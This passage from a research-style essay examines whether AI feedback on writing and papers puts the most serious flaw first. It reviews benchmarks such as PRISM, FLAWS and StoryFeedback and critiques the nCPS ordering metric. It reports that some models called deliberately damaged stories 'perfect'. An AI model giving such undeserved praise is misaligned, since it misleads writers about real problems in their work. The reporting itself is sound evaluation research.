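# Whether AI Feedback Puts the Most Serious Problem First

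## What it takes to put the worst problem first

Feedback is commentary that helps people improve their work or helps others decide what to do with it. Teachers write it on essays, referees on research papers, and programmers on one another's code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write it too. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated peer reviewers, cites estimates that 17 to 21 per cent of reviews at recent leading conferences involved help from a language model. Every paper submitted to the main track of the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence received an AI review.

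Most reviews mix comments of very unequal weight. To prioritise is to tell them apart and to put the weightiest where the author will notice it and act on it. A small invented case shows what that takes. A student hands in this summary of a study:

> **Sleep and Students.** We asked 400 first-year students how long they slept on weeknights and collected their exam marks at the end of term. Students who slept eight hours or more scored six points higher on average than students who slept less than six. Universities that start lectures later in the morning will therefore raise there students' marks.

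The last sentence does not follow from the ones before it. Students who slept longer did better, but the same pattern would appear if students with evening jobs both slept less and studied less, and the study did not test moving lectures. The summary also has a title that is too general, does not state the scale of the marks, and uses "there" for "their".

One of the three reviewers begins: "Your recommendation does not follow from the survey. Students with evening jobs may sleep less and also study less, and you did not change the time of any lecture. Cut the last sentence, or test it." The reviewer then comments on the title and the spelling.

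Another writes: "A clear summary with a good-sized sample. The title could be more specific. 'There' should be 'their'. Please say what the marks are out of. You might also consider whether other factors could explain the link between sleep and marks." The fatal problem appears only in the fifth sentence, where it is phrased as a suggestion.

The remaining reviewer makes the same first four comments and then asks in which year the survey took place.

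None of these replies is wrong, but an author who follows every comment from the last reviewer ends up with a tidier summary that gives universities the same unfounded advice. *Responding to Student Writing* (Sommers, 1982) described this outcome in classrooms long before language models. Sommers and her colleagues studied the comments of thirty-five teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma, and found that students quite often followed every comment without improving the draft much, and that some made it worse.

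A comment can be sensible and still miss what matters, so researchers who score feedback have to ask about correctness and importance separately. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, a study of feedback on school history essays, gives the example of advice to address a counterargument in an essay that has no clear main claim. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked raters of AI comments on short stories whether following a suggestion would improve the story and, in a separate question, whether it would fix the biggest issue.

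### Four steps

Each of the three reviewers had to find the problems, judge how serious each one was, choose which to raise and in what order, and put them into words. A reviewer can fail at any one of these steps and still do the others well.

A reviewer who knows that correlation is not causation can still read past the word "therefore", and skill in ranking doesn't help with a problem the reviewer has missed. People miss many problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions of people trying out a product. Together they found 93 problems, but all four found only 20 per cent of these, and 46 per cent appeared on only one evaluator's list. Current language models do well on at least the easier cases. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test built by inserting errors into ten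 psychology papers. The models caught the first, basic set of errors immediately, so the test needed harder ones.

A reviewer can notice a problem and still misjudge how serious it is. For example, they may see the leap from sleep to lecture times but take it for a slip of phrasing. Jacobsen and colleagues also asked each evaluator to pick the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, so that no one would leave out a problem just because they hadn't found it. No problem appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and more than half of the problems picked appeared on only one.

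A reviewer who has found the unsupported recommendation and knows that it is fatal can still hide it by putting the comments in the wrong order. One reason is that most of the problems a reviewer finds are likely to be minor. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, reported that evaluators inspecting an interface are more likely to find any given major problem than any given minor one, but that they find more minor problems in total. A reviewer who reports everything will therefore usually produce a list of mostly small points. Another reason is the habit of listing concerns in the order of the manuscript. In NordMedia Network's *A Good Peer Review*, a journal editor named Gibbs describes referees who do this, which makes every point look equally important and fails to connect small concerns that together amount to a large one. On the sleep summary, such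 a referee would start with the title and reach the recommendation last. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues count it as a failure of the review when critical flaws are buried beneath minor ones, and they score this separately from the share of flaws that the reviewer finds.

Deciding what to deal with first is also different from judging severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has its engineers record a bug's severity and priority in separate fields, because priority alone "conflates severity with scheduling". Engineers may fix a trivial bug before a serious one if the trivial fix takes a minute and the serious one has to wait for a redesign.

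Even when the most serious problem comes first, weak wording can hide how serious it is. From "You might also consider whether other factors could explain the link", an author cannot tell that the recommendation has to go. Sommers complained that teachers gave students no "scale of concerns", so that a remark about spelling carried the same weight as a remark about logic. One teacher told a student to check the commas and semi-colons "and think more about what you are thinking about". The comment also has to persuade people that the problem is worth fixing. *Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation*, which followed a real software project, found that the major cost lay in fixing problems rather than finding them, and concluded that a severity rating has to be convincing enough to justify the expense.

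Readers can seldom tell from a finished review which step failed. The reviewer who never mentioned the recommendation may have missed the flaw, noticed it but thought it trivial, or thought it serious but left it out to spare the student's feelings. Closer reading would help a reviewer who missed the flaw, but not one who left it out to be kind.

### Critical flaws, minor flaws and nitpicks

Severity is how much harm a problem does if nobody corrects it. Princeton's *Heuristics explained*, a handout on evaluating user interfaces, breaks this harm down into how often the problem occurs, how hard it is to overcome, and whether it keeps coming back. Its ratings run from 0, for something the evaluator does not consider a usability problem, through 1, for a cosmetic problem, to 4, for a catastrophe that the makers must fix before release.

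A flaw is critical if it undermines the main purpose of the work, and minor otherwise. Peer reviewers define the two slightly differently. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues call a flaw critical if fixing it takes new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a core claim, and minor if an editorial revision is enough. In borderline cases they ask whether the fix could plausibly alter the main conclusions. *Tips for peer reviewing journal manuscripts* (2025) calls an issue major if it could substantially change the results, the conclusions or the reader's understanding, even if a change to the text would settle it. The sleep summary shows why the effort of fixing a flaw is a poor guide on its own. Its author can fix the fatal problem by deleting one sentence, which takes no longer than changing the title, but that sentence is the core claim.

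A nitpick is a correct comment about something minor. Programmers often use the word, and Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests labeling a comment "Nit" when the developer technically ought to make the change but it "won't hugely impact things". It also suggests "Optional" for ideas the developer may decline and "FYI" for ideas the developer need only think about for the future. The guide says that without labels, developers may think every comment is mandatory.

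### Higher-order and lower-order concerns

Writing teachers describe the same difficulty by separating higher-order concerns (argument, content and structure) from lower-order concerns (grammar, spelling and punctuation). Mackiewicz and Thompson, in *The Global-Local Dualism in Writing Center Studies*, trace the split to how examiners marked essays. In the early 1960s, Braddock and colleagues recommended scoring ideas, support and organisation apart from diction, grammar and mechanics, and found that raters' impression of the grammar influenced the whole mark. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers studying how people compose turned the split into an order of work, with higher-order concerns first. They observed that students who corrected sentences too early interrupted their own thinking.

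The terms "higher-order concerns" and "lower-order concerns" entered the training of writing tutors in 1984, when Reigstad and McAndrew published a guide with the rule that higher-order concerns come first. These were thesis or focus, voice or tone, organisation, and development. Lower-order concerns involved units of a sentence or less. A student essay that Sommers discusses shows the kind of problem Reigstad and McAndrew wanted tutors to catch. The student argued that the United States must use nuclear power because it is the least bad option, but also that it is quite safe and should be the country's main source of energy. Each argument casts doubt on the other, and correcting individual sentences will not reconcile them.

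The split between higher-order and lower-order concerns is useful, but it does not measure severity. A misplaced decimal point in a table of drug doses is a lower-order error that may kill someone. Mackiewicz and Thompson describe a tutor who suggested replacing "ideologies" with "social structures" in a student's thesis about imperialism, a change in wording that altered what the whole paper was about. They also cite Blau and Hall, who argued that language is a higher-order concern for many people writing in a second language, because readers cannot follow the argument until the language improves. Barney says formatting is a higher-order concern in technical writing, because readers depend on it to take in a page at a glance.

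### Serious for which purpose

How much harm a problem does depends on the purpose of the work and what the reader of the review has to do next. An editor deciding whether to accept the sleep summary needs to know about the unsupported recommendation and little else. The summary's author, who has another draft to write, needs the same comment but can leave the spelling for now, because the misspelled "there" is in the sentence that is about to be cut. Sommers argues more generally that students gain little from correcting sentences that will probably disappear before the next draft.

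A teacher also has to think about the student's later essays. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* defines well-prioritised feedback as both essential and attainable, given the ability shown in the student's essay. By that definition, a teacher might reasonably skip the most serious flaw if the student could not yet fix it, and address the most serious one the student could fix. Code reviewers face a milder form of the same conflict. In Google's guide, the primary goal of code review is to get the best possible change to the code, and a secondary goal is to improve the developer's skills, which sometimes means pointing out a problem and leaving the developer to solve it.

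Publishing a document can cause harms that have nothing to do with the quality of its argument. If the student had attached a spreadsheet with the names and marks of all 400 participants, the argument would be no worse, but a press officer about to publish the summary would have to deal with the spreadsheet first. The ranking can differ even within one organisation. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* defines severity as the scope of a bug's effect on Firefox, and gives crashes with data loss as an example of the top level, S1. Mozilla's *Bug Triage*, which is for the team that ships new versions, uses the same labels but defines S1 as a fault that blocks releases.

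To name the most important problem, a reviewer must know or guess why the author wants the review. A language model that receives only a text and the words "give me feedback" has to guess. Two reviewers who rank the same problems differently may both be right, each for a different purpose.

### Reasons for a different order

Many teachers put encouragement before the worst problem. The people who wrote the human feedback for *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* had learned a routine called "glow and grow", in which they affirmed something specific in the essay and then named something to improve. Sommers herself, in later advice reported by the Harvard Graduate School of Education, urges teachers always to highlight a paper's strengths and stresses how personal feedback feels to first-year students. Referees get similar advice. *Tips for peer reviewing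 journal manuscripts* places a paper's merits in the overview, before the major issues, and PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals, asks referees to include positive feedback and to separate major issues from minor ones. The reasoning is that a discouraged author may stop revising. Whether praise keeps authors revising is an empirical question, but one sentence of praise need not bury the worst problem. The reply that named the fatal problem fifth put three small corrections ahead of it, as well as praise.

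Small points can also deserve to come first. If a second-language writer's sentences are hard to follow, a tutor may have to sort out the language before they can discuss the argument. In conversation, a small question sometimes leads to a large one. Mackiewicz and Thompson reproduce an exchange in which a tutor asked what a student meant by "fantasize disorder", and the student started to work out new content for the paper while explaining the phrase. Gates Open Research's *How to write a constructive peer review report* puts major issues before minor ones but recommends following the order of the article within each group, so that the author can work through the list easily.

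If feedback starts with easy points, some authors may never get past them. According to the University of Denver's *13 Ways of Looking at Response, with Advice*, unskilled writers largely cannot tell which comments matter most, and they tend to fix surface errors because those are easier. If so, putting easy points first is a poor choice for beginners, though it suits authors who will work through the whole list. Beginners are also the least able to notice when the list is missing something.

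The first question about AI feedback is how often a language model reviewing a flawed text puts the critical flaw where the writer will see it and understand how serious it is. The second is which of the four steps failed when the model doesn't do this.

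## How researchers measure whether the worst problem comes first

To measure how well a review prioritises, researchers need a list of the text's real problems, a judgement of how serious each one is, and a rule for scoring the order of the comments. A mistake in any of these can give a poor review a high score.

### Where the right answer comes from

Many researchers plant the faults themselves. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They had a language model list each paper's main claims and then rewrite a passage so that one of the claims no longer held. After filtering out errors that were invalid or too easy, they had 713 flawed papers, and they knew where each error was and which claim it broke. Human checkers looked at 59 errors from each of the two models used and judged 90 per cent of one model's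 errors and 97 per cent of the other's to be genuine scientific errors. Rashkin and colleagues planted problems in short stories in much the same way.

A planted error gives researchers one known problem, but the paper may have others that nobody has catalogued. If one of these is serious and the model opens with it, the scorer records a miss. Xi and colleagues used accepted papers partly to make this less likely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but the researchers did not check.

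Scores also depend on which errors researchers choose to plant. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model could find again after planting it. After this and the earlier filters, only 7 per cent of the errors written by GPT 5 were left. Low scores on such a set are partly a result of the filter. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* spread its errors evenly over the categories of a checklist, but nobody knows how common each category is in published papers, and the errors models miss may be the common ones.

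Researchers can label planted faults by severity, but the labels don't always measure harm. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, levels that mostly reflect how easy an error is to see. Their subtle mathematical error is a flipped sign on a minor term, and their blatant one is an equation whose units make no sense. General errors range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. A flipped sign could ruin a result, while percentages that add up to more than 100, a blatant numerical error, could be a slip in one table. The team also warns that the levels are comparable only within one type of error. Nearly every system they tested found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, as one would expect of any reader, whether or not the reader cares about harm.

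Another approach is to have experts find and grade existing problems. Xi and colleagues describe one such dataset, by Son and colleagues, in which people annotated 91 errors in 83 papers. The labels are reliable, but making them is slow and expensive. Papers withdrawn by their authors are a cheaper source of natural errors, but the withdrawal notes often don't specify the error. Experts also disagree about seriousness, as Jacobsen's usability evaluators did.

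Some researchers use consensus to measure seriousness instead of asking anyone to judge it, on the theory that a problem several reviewers raise independently is probably important. But reviewers seldom raise the same problems. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found that 83.6 per cent of the flaws raised by human reviewers of machine-learning papers came from a single reviewer. Their model judge, which read the papers, upheld 94.2 per cent of these flaws and 96.4 per cent of those raised by several reviewers. The model was biased towards upholding flaws, so both figures are probably too high, but the gap between them is small. Experts checked part of the data and judged 53 flaws raised by only one reviewer to be both valid and critical. A consensus standard would have discarded all of them. It would also favour problems that are easy to notice, since several reviewers are more likely to raise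 those.

Researchers can also look at what the author changed after reading the review. This measures something people want feedback to achieve, but authors have many reasons to act on a comment. Correcting a spelling is much quicker than running a new experiment, so a count of changes will favour nitpicks. The bias is probably worst with beginners, who prefer easy fixes. Sommers also found that students can follow every comment without improving the draft. An author who leaves a critical flaw alone may have disagreed with the comment, run out of time, or abandoned the paper.

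I would trust planted faults most for testing whether a reviewer can find a known serious problem, and expert labels most for deciding which real problem is worst.

### Counting hits

The simplest score records whether the target problem is in the first comment (top-1) or among the first few (top-k). Xi and colleagues asked five models that were current in late 2025 to list up to ten suspect passages from each flawed paper, with the most significant first. A passage counted as a hit if its wording was close to the planted error's or if a model judge decided that the two matched. This automatic check agreed with two human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

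GPT 5 did best over the full list. Its first passage identified the planted error in 9.0 per cent of papers, its first three in 19.2 per cent, and its full list in 39.1 per cent. Xi and colleagues treat k, the number of passages counted from the top of the list, as a stand-in for effort, since a person has to check every passage above the one that matters. Newer models find many more planted errors, at least on sets with less severe filtering. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81 per cent of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues put into machine-learning papers.

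A low top-1 score can mean that the model missed the error or that it found the error but ranked it low. Dividing the top-1 score by the share of papers in which the model listed the error at all helps to distinguish the two. GPT 5 put the planted error first in 9.0 per cent of papers and somewhere on its list in 39.1 per cent, so it ranked the error first in a little under a quarter of the papers where it found it. Its lists averaged eight or nine passages, so a random order would have put the error first about one time in eight, or somewhat more often because several passages could match the same error. Grok 4 found the error in only 23.4 per cent of papers but put it first in 8.8 per cent, which is more than a third of the papers where it found it. Its lists were shorter, at about five passages, which accounts for some of the difference. Someone with time to check only one passage would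 find the planted error about equally often with either model.

These models were asked to produce a ranked list of errors. People who ask for feedback usually get several paragraphs of prose, and a model may behave differently when it isn't asked to rank anything. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which describes the AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, therefore looks for planted faults in complete free-form reviews. A finished review can also omit errors that the model found. The automated reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) keeps a log while it reads, and it sometimes recorded a planted error in the log but left it out of the review. Such an error counts as undetected if a test scores only the review, and as a success if it scores only the log.

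When a text has several known problems, researchers can measure a review's recall, the share of those problems it catches. Overall recall is a poor guide to priorities because most problems are minor. Suppose the sleep summary has five real problems: the unsupported recommendation, the title, the spelling, the missing scale for the marks and the missing year of the survey. The reviewer who never mentioned the recommendation caught the other four, for a recall of 80 per cent, while the reviewer who opened with it caught three, for 60 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by calculating recall separately for each level of severity. Recall on critical flaws alone is 0 per cent for the reviewer who missed the recommendation and 100 per cent for the one who opened with it.

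A reviewer can raise even its critical recall by complaining about everything, so researchers also need to measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues ran each reviewer on clean copies of the papers as well as flawed ones, and used a panel of models and some mechanical checks to judge which complaints about the clean copies were false. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of those complaints were false.

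### The PRISM benchmark

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues use severity-split recall and a separate score for order to assess both human and automated reviews. They took 200 papers from each of three machine-learning conferences (ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025). Of the 600 papers, 404 had been accepted and 196 rejected. They collected the human reviews and generated 3,000 more with five automated reviewers. SEA, CycleReviewer and DeepReview are models trained further for reviewing, while Reviewer2 and TreeReview take a general-purpose model through a series of questions. Most of the five run on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading chatbots.

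A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the summary, weaknesses and questions in every review of a paper, picks out the separate criticisms, and merges those that describe the same problem. It then reads the paper and decides whether each problem is real and, if so, whether it is critical or minor. The real problems go into a pool for that paper, including any that only one reviewer raised. The judge is not told how many reviewers raised a problem, or which ones.

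A review's critical recall is the share of the pool's critical flaws that it mentions, and its minor recall is the same for minor flaws. The score for order is the normalised Critique Prioritization Score, or nCPS. Each valid flaw in the review has a weight *w*, which is 2 for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor one, and a position *p*, which is 1 for the earliest. The raw score adds up the weights, with a discount for later positions:

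CPS = sum of *w* / log₂(*p* + 1)

Dividing by iCPS, the raw score of the same flaws with all the critical ones first, gives the final score:

nCPS = CPS / iCPS

Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues give the example of a review that raises four valid flaws in the order minor, critical, minor, critical. The discounts for the four positions are 1, 1.585, 2 and 2.322, so CPS is 1.000 + 1.262 + 0.500 + 0.861 = 3.623. With both critical flaws first, the sum would be 2.000 + 1.262 + 0.500 + 0.431 = 4.193. The nCPS is 3.623 / 4.193, or 0.864. This is below the 0.92 average for shuffling these four flaws at random, and even the worst possible order, with both critical flaws at the end, gets 0.83.

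The averages over all 600 papers were as follows.

| Reviewer | Critical recall | Minor recall | nCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.311 | 0.253 | 0.975 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 | 0.972 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.967 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.977 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.969 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.984 |

Reviewer2 mentioned about twice as large a share of the critical flaws as human reviews did. TreeReview mentioned a larger share of the minor flaws than human reviews did but a smaller share of the critical ones, which a single recall figure would not have shown. The judge rejected about 3.6 per cent of Reviewer2's criticisms as invalid and about 16.2 per cent of CycleReviewer's. Both rates are lower bounds because the judge errs toward accepting criticisms.

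As a side effect, pooling favours reviewers that raise many flaws. If only Reviewer2 raises a flaw and the judge accepts it, the flaw enters the pool and counts as a hit for Reviewer2 and a miss for everyone else. Flaws that nobody raised never enter the pool. A critical recall of 0.644 therefore means that a reviewer found 64 per cent of the critical flaws in the pool. Its share of all critical flaws in the papers is lower if there were any that no reviewer raised.

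### What an nCPS of 0.97 means

The reviewers' order scores in the table are all within 0.02 of each other. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues decline to rank the reviewers by these scores, but they conclude that all reviewers put critical flaws first, which is a stronger claim than the score can support.

If a review lists ten valid flaws and one is critical, the nCPS is 1 when the critical flaw comes first, 0.93 when it comes second, 0.91 when it comes third, and still 0.87 when it comes last. A random order averages 0.90. The range is narrow because the minor flaws supply most of the total. Ten flaws of weight 1 add up to 4.54 in any order, and the critical flaw's extra weight adds from 0.29 in last place to 1 in first. If a critical flaw counted for ten times as much as a minor one, last place would score 0.53 and a random order would average 0.64.

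Adding minor points can even raise the score of a list that puts its only critical flaw last. Such a list scores 0.84 with four items, 0.87 with ten and 0.90 with twenty, although an author would presumably find the flaw hardest to notice in the list of twenty.

nCPS is a version of NDCG, a measure search engineers use to judge whether the most relevant pages come first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that with the usual logarithmic discount, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the list grows without limit. They also proved that NDCG can still distinguish two substantially different ranking methods on long enough lists, because the better one keeps a small but consistent lead. A score near 1 can therefore still be useful. But their result concerns very long lists, and a review may contain only a handful of flaws.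 With lists that short, small differences between averages can easily come from something other than the order of the flaws.

The mix of flaws in a review also affects its score. A review whose flaws are all minor or all critical scores 1 in any order, as does a review with only one flaw. The appendix to PRISM describes an ICML paper for which the judge found 20 valid flaws and called all of them minor, so every review that raised at least one of them scores 1. Some of those labels are debatable. One "minor" flaw was a possible gap in the justification for a theorem, and the judge's instructions class flaws that need a revised proof as critical.

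A review that identifies no valid flaws gets the lowest score, 0. A few such reviews can affect the average more than any difference in the order of flaws. If 99 reviews average 0.98 and one identifies no valid flaws, the average for all 100 drops to 0.97.

Praise and invalid criticisms do not affect a flaw's position. The appendix calculates nCPS over the valid flaws that match the pool, in order of appearance, and the judge extracts nothing from the section on strengths. A critical flaw can therefore follow three paragraphs of praise and five mistaken complaints and still be in position 1. One passage in the appendix describes the score as measuring order within each section of the review, although the formula and the example use a single list. On either reading, nCPS measures the order of the valid flaws relative to one another, not how much an author has to read before reaching the worst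 one.

The three reviews of the sleep summary show how far the scores can diverge.

| Review | First criticism is critical | Critical recall | Minor recall | nCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the recommendation | Yes | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Raises the recommendation last | No | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.84 |
| Never mentions the recommendation | No | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

By nCPS, the review that missed the fatal problem ties with the best one and beats the review that at least mentioned it.

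An average of 0.97 is higher than a random order would give in the examples with ten flaws or four, so it is consistent with reviewers who usually raise critical flaws early. It is also consistent with much less reliable ordering. If every review had ten flaws with one critical, and 70 per cent of reviews were in perfect order while the other 30 per cent were in random order, the average would be 0.97. If nine of the ten flaws were critical, a random order would average 0.98. Without knowing the mix of flaws in each review, one can't say how much of the 0.97 comes from good ordering.

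Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues added two general-purpose models as a baseline, giving each the full paper and a single prompt asking for a standard conference review, on a subset of 60 papers. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the lowest nCPS in the main set-up, at 0.949, against 0.981 for human reviews of the same papers. Its critical recall was higher than that of the human reviews, at 0.685 against 0.370. The other model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a critical recall of 0.563 and an nCPS of 0.970. DeepSeek's nCPS deficit of 0.032 is about a third of the distance between random and perfect order in the ten-flaw example. The model may find many flaws but order them badly. The deficit may also arise because a review that raises many flaws of both kinds has more chances to misplace one than a review that raises two. The result deserves a follow-up because giving a general-purpose model a single prompt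 is probably closer to how most people ask for feedback than using any of the five specialised systems.

### Disagreement about severity

All of these scores, except a plain hit on a planted fault, depend on someone deciding which flaws are critical. To check the judge, Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues had 20 experienced researchers label flaws from 30 of the papers. The experts and the judge agreed fairly well about whether a flaw was real, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.875. Their weighted kappa on severity was 0.347, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If critical and minor flaws were equally common, that kappa would mean the experts and the judge labeled about one flaw in three differently.

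The paper also reports that 100 per cent of the severity labels were within one step of each other. This figure is uninformative because the scale has only two labels, so any two ratings would be within one step.

Changing the severity labels can change a review's nCPS by more than the spread between the reviewers. Suppose a review lists ten flaws, with a missing experiment first and a gap in a proof fifth. It scores 1 if the judge considers only the missing experiment critical, but 0.89 if an expert considers only the gap in the proof critical. Across many reviews, some of these changes cancel out. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found borderline calls in both directions for every system, and when they replaced the judge's severity labels with the experts', only systems that were already tied changed places. This is reassuring for comparisons between systems, but less so for judging whether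 a particular review put the worst problem first.

The results also depend on which model acts as judge. On 150 papers, the team repeated the whole analysis with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol in place of Gemini. Reviewer2 had the highest critical recall under all three judges, but its lead over human reviews varied from 0.613 against 0.308 with Gemini to 0.425 against 0.374 with Haiku. It found about twice as many critical flaws as humans only when Gemini was the judge.

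For nCPS, even the ranking of the systems changed. With Gemini as judge, CycleReviewer tied for first place at 0.977, but it came last with Haiku (0.894) and GPT-5.6-Sol (0.783). The drop has little to do with how the reviews ordered their flaws, because reviews that contained a valid flaw scored between 0.97 and 0.99. An average of 0.783 therefore implies that GPT-5.6-Sol found no valid flaw in about a fifth of CycleReviewer's reviews. Even with Gemini as the judge both times, SEA had the highest nCPS on the full 600 papers and the lowest on the subset of 150.

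Rewording the judge's prompts had a similar effect. The team used Kendall's tau to compare each new ranking of the six reviewer types with the original. Tau is 1 when the orders are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. With paraphrased prompts, tau was 0.867 for critical recall and 0.200 for nCPS. Much of the instability in nCPS is noise, since rerunning the original prompts on the same 30 papers gave a tau of only 0.067. The same rerun gave 0.600 for critical recall.

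### Scores to report together

Studies should report critical recall (the share of the most serious flaws that a reviewer finds) first, because a reviewer cannot prioritise a problem it has not found. They should also state where the list of flaws came from, and report the false-alarm rate alongside recall so that a reviewer can't improve its score by objecting to everything.

The most informative measure of order is how often a critical flaw appears in the first comment, or the first three, among reviews that mention one at all. Praise and invalid criticisms should count as comments, since the author has to read them too. Studies that use nCPS should exclude reviews with no valid flaws, report separately on reviews with both critical and minor flaws, and give the average score for a random shuffle of the same flaws. Readers could then see that a score of 0.90 is chance level for some reviews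 and clearly better than chance for others.

Having at least two people or judges label severity would show how much the result depends on who did the labelling. When they disagree about which flaw is worst, accepting either one as a correct first comment is fairer than letting one judge's borderline call decide the score.

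## Finding the biggest problem: tests with planted faults

Most tests with planted faults show only whether a model noticed the damage. StoryFeedback, a dataset of damaged short stories from Rashkin and colleagues, also separates correct advice from the advice that matters most. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but later tests have seldom made this distinction.

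### Damaged short stories

The team took 326 short stories from public collections, some only five sentences long, and made three damaged copies of each. In one story, a family on vacation asks a stranger to take a group photograph. The stranger agrees ("They obliged"), and the picture becomes the family's favorite. For the first copy, the team used software to translate the story into German and back ten times, which turned "They obliged" into "You hesitated". For the second, they swapped two neighboring sentences, so the family had its favorite picture before the stranger agreed to take it. For the third, they removed the sentence about asking the stranger, so a reader could not tell who "they" were.

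Eight models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, commented on the originals and the damaged copies in response to four prompts. The team drew 1,920 of the 83,456 replies, and three people rated each. The raters wrote their own feedback on a story before they saw the model's. If the model had suggested changes, they judged whether the suggestions were correct and whether at least one would fix the story's biggest problem. For damaged copies, they then saw the original and judged whether the suggestions would undo the damage.

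On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.834 for correctness and 0.757 for fixing the biggest problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.792 and 0.703. All eight models scored lower for fixing the biggest problem than for correctness, and Gemma 27B had the widest gap, with scores of 0.755 and 0.614. Rashkin and colleagues conclude that models often give sound advice but miss the main issue.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rules. One rule narrows it, because a list with one wrong suggestion got only half marks for correctness but full marks on the biggest problem if any suggestion identified it. Another widens it, because when a rater saw no big problem in the story, the score was 0, as if the feedback had missed one. This should matter most for undamaged stories, and the gap is widest there, but it still averages 0.08 on the damaged copies.

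| Story | Correctness | Fixes the biggest problem | Undoes the damage | Called "perfect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.630 | 0.485 | n/a | 23% |
| Repeatedly translated | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.577 | 13% |
| Two sentences swapped | 0.691 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 15% |
| One sentence deleted | 0.666 | 0.545 | 0.367 | 21% |

Deleted sentences were the hardest damage to spot. Models called stories with missing sentences perfect almost as often as they did the originals. Damage from repeated translation was the easiest to spot, probably because it leaves odd wording.

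Raters also disagreed about which problem was biggest. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.33, compared with 0.40 for correctness. Averaging three ratings removes some of this noise, but a difference of a few hundredths between two models is still weak evidence that one is better.

### Undeserved praise

In every prompt, the researchers told the model to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if it found no problems. Since a quarter of the stories were undamaged, a model that gave this verdict at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The two Bloomz models did no better. GPT-4 was right 40 per cent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate, 52 per cent, which means that nearly half of its "perfect" verdicts went to stories the researchers had damaged.

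Raters were somewhat more lenient and agreed with 57 per cent of GPT-4's praise, presumably because some damaged copies still read well enough. They agreed with one another less on this question than on any other (alpha = 0.15).

The headline scores also exclude replies that suggested no changes, so calling a damaged story perfect did not count as a miss. GPT-4 called about a fifth of the rated stories perfect, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about a twentieth. Counting all of those replies as failures would lower GPT-4's score to about 0.61 and Gemini's to about 0.67, which would reverse the order of the two models. That count is too harsh, though, because some of the stories needed no changes.

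### Why longer lists scored higher

The four prompts gave very different results, pooled here over all eight models.

| Prompt | Average length in characters | Correctness | Fixes the biggest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the problem | 97 | 0.577 | 0.437 |
| One sentence | 97 | 0.689 | 0.538 |
| Bulleted list | 543 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Bulleted list with categories | 445 | 0.747 | 0.719 |

Rashkin and colleagues were surprised that models did worst when told directly to look for a problem. One explanation is that a list has more chances to include the biggest problem, since raters gave full credit if any item addressed it, wherever it stood in the list. A one-sentence reply addressed it 54 per cent of the time. At least one of two independent suggestions of the same quality would do so 79 per cent of the time, which is more than either kind of list achieved. The extra chances are therefore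 enough to explain the lists' lead over the one-sentence replies. The scores are not evidence that writing a list helps a model choose the biggest problem, and a writer who receives seven bullet points still has to make that choice.

Length can't explain the difference in scores between the two short prompts, "address the most important problem in the text" and "There is one problem in this text. Can you find it?" Part of the second prompt's low score may come from weak models that misunderstood the task. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 called the story perfect in 85 per cent of its replies to that prompt, and the larger Bloomz model's replies averaged 17 characters.

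Length also doesn't explain why the list with categories did better than the plain one, since its replies were shorter. The categories included text that is "badly ordered" and text that "needs more information", which nearly describes the effects of swapping and deleting sentences. The prompt may therefore have helped by giving away part of the answer. A writer who doesn't know what is wrong with a story could not give such a precise hint, though a general checklist might still help.

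In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) list failure to identify the most critical writing issue as a known fault of AI feedback, and they trained a model to correct it.

### Errors that break a paper's main claim

A research paper can go wrong in many more places than a five-sentence story. Each error that Xi and colleagues planted for FLAWS undermines a central claim, so a model that correctly assessed the error should have put it near the top of its list.

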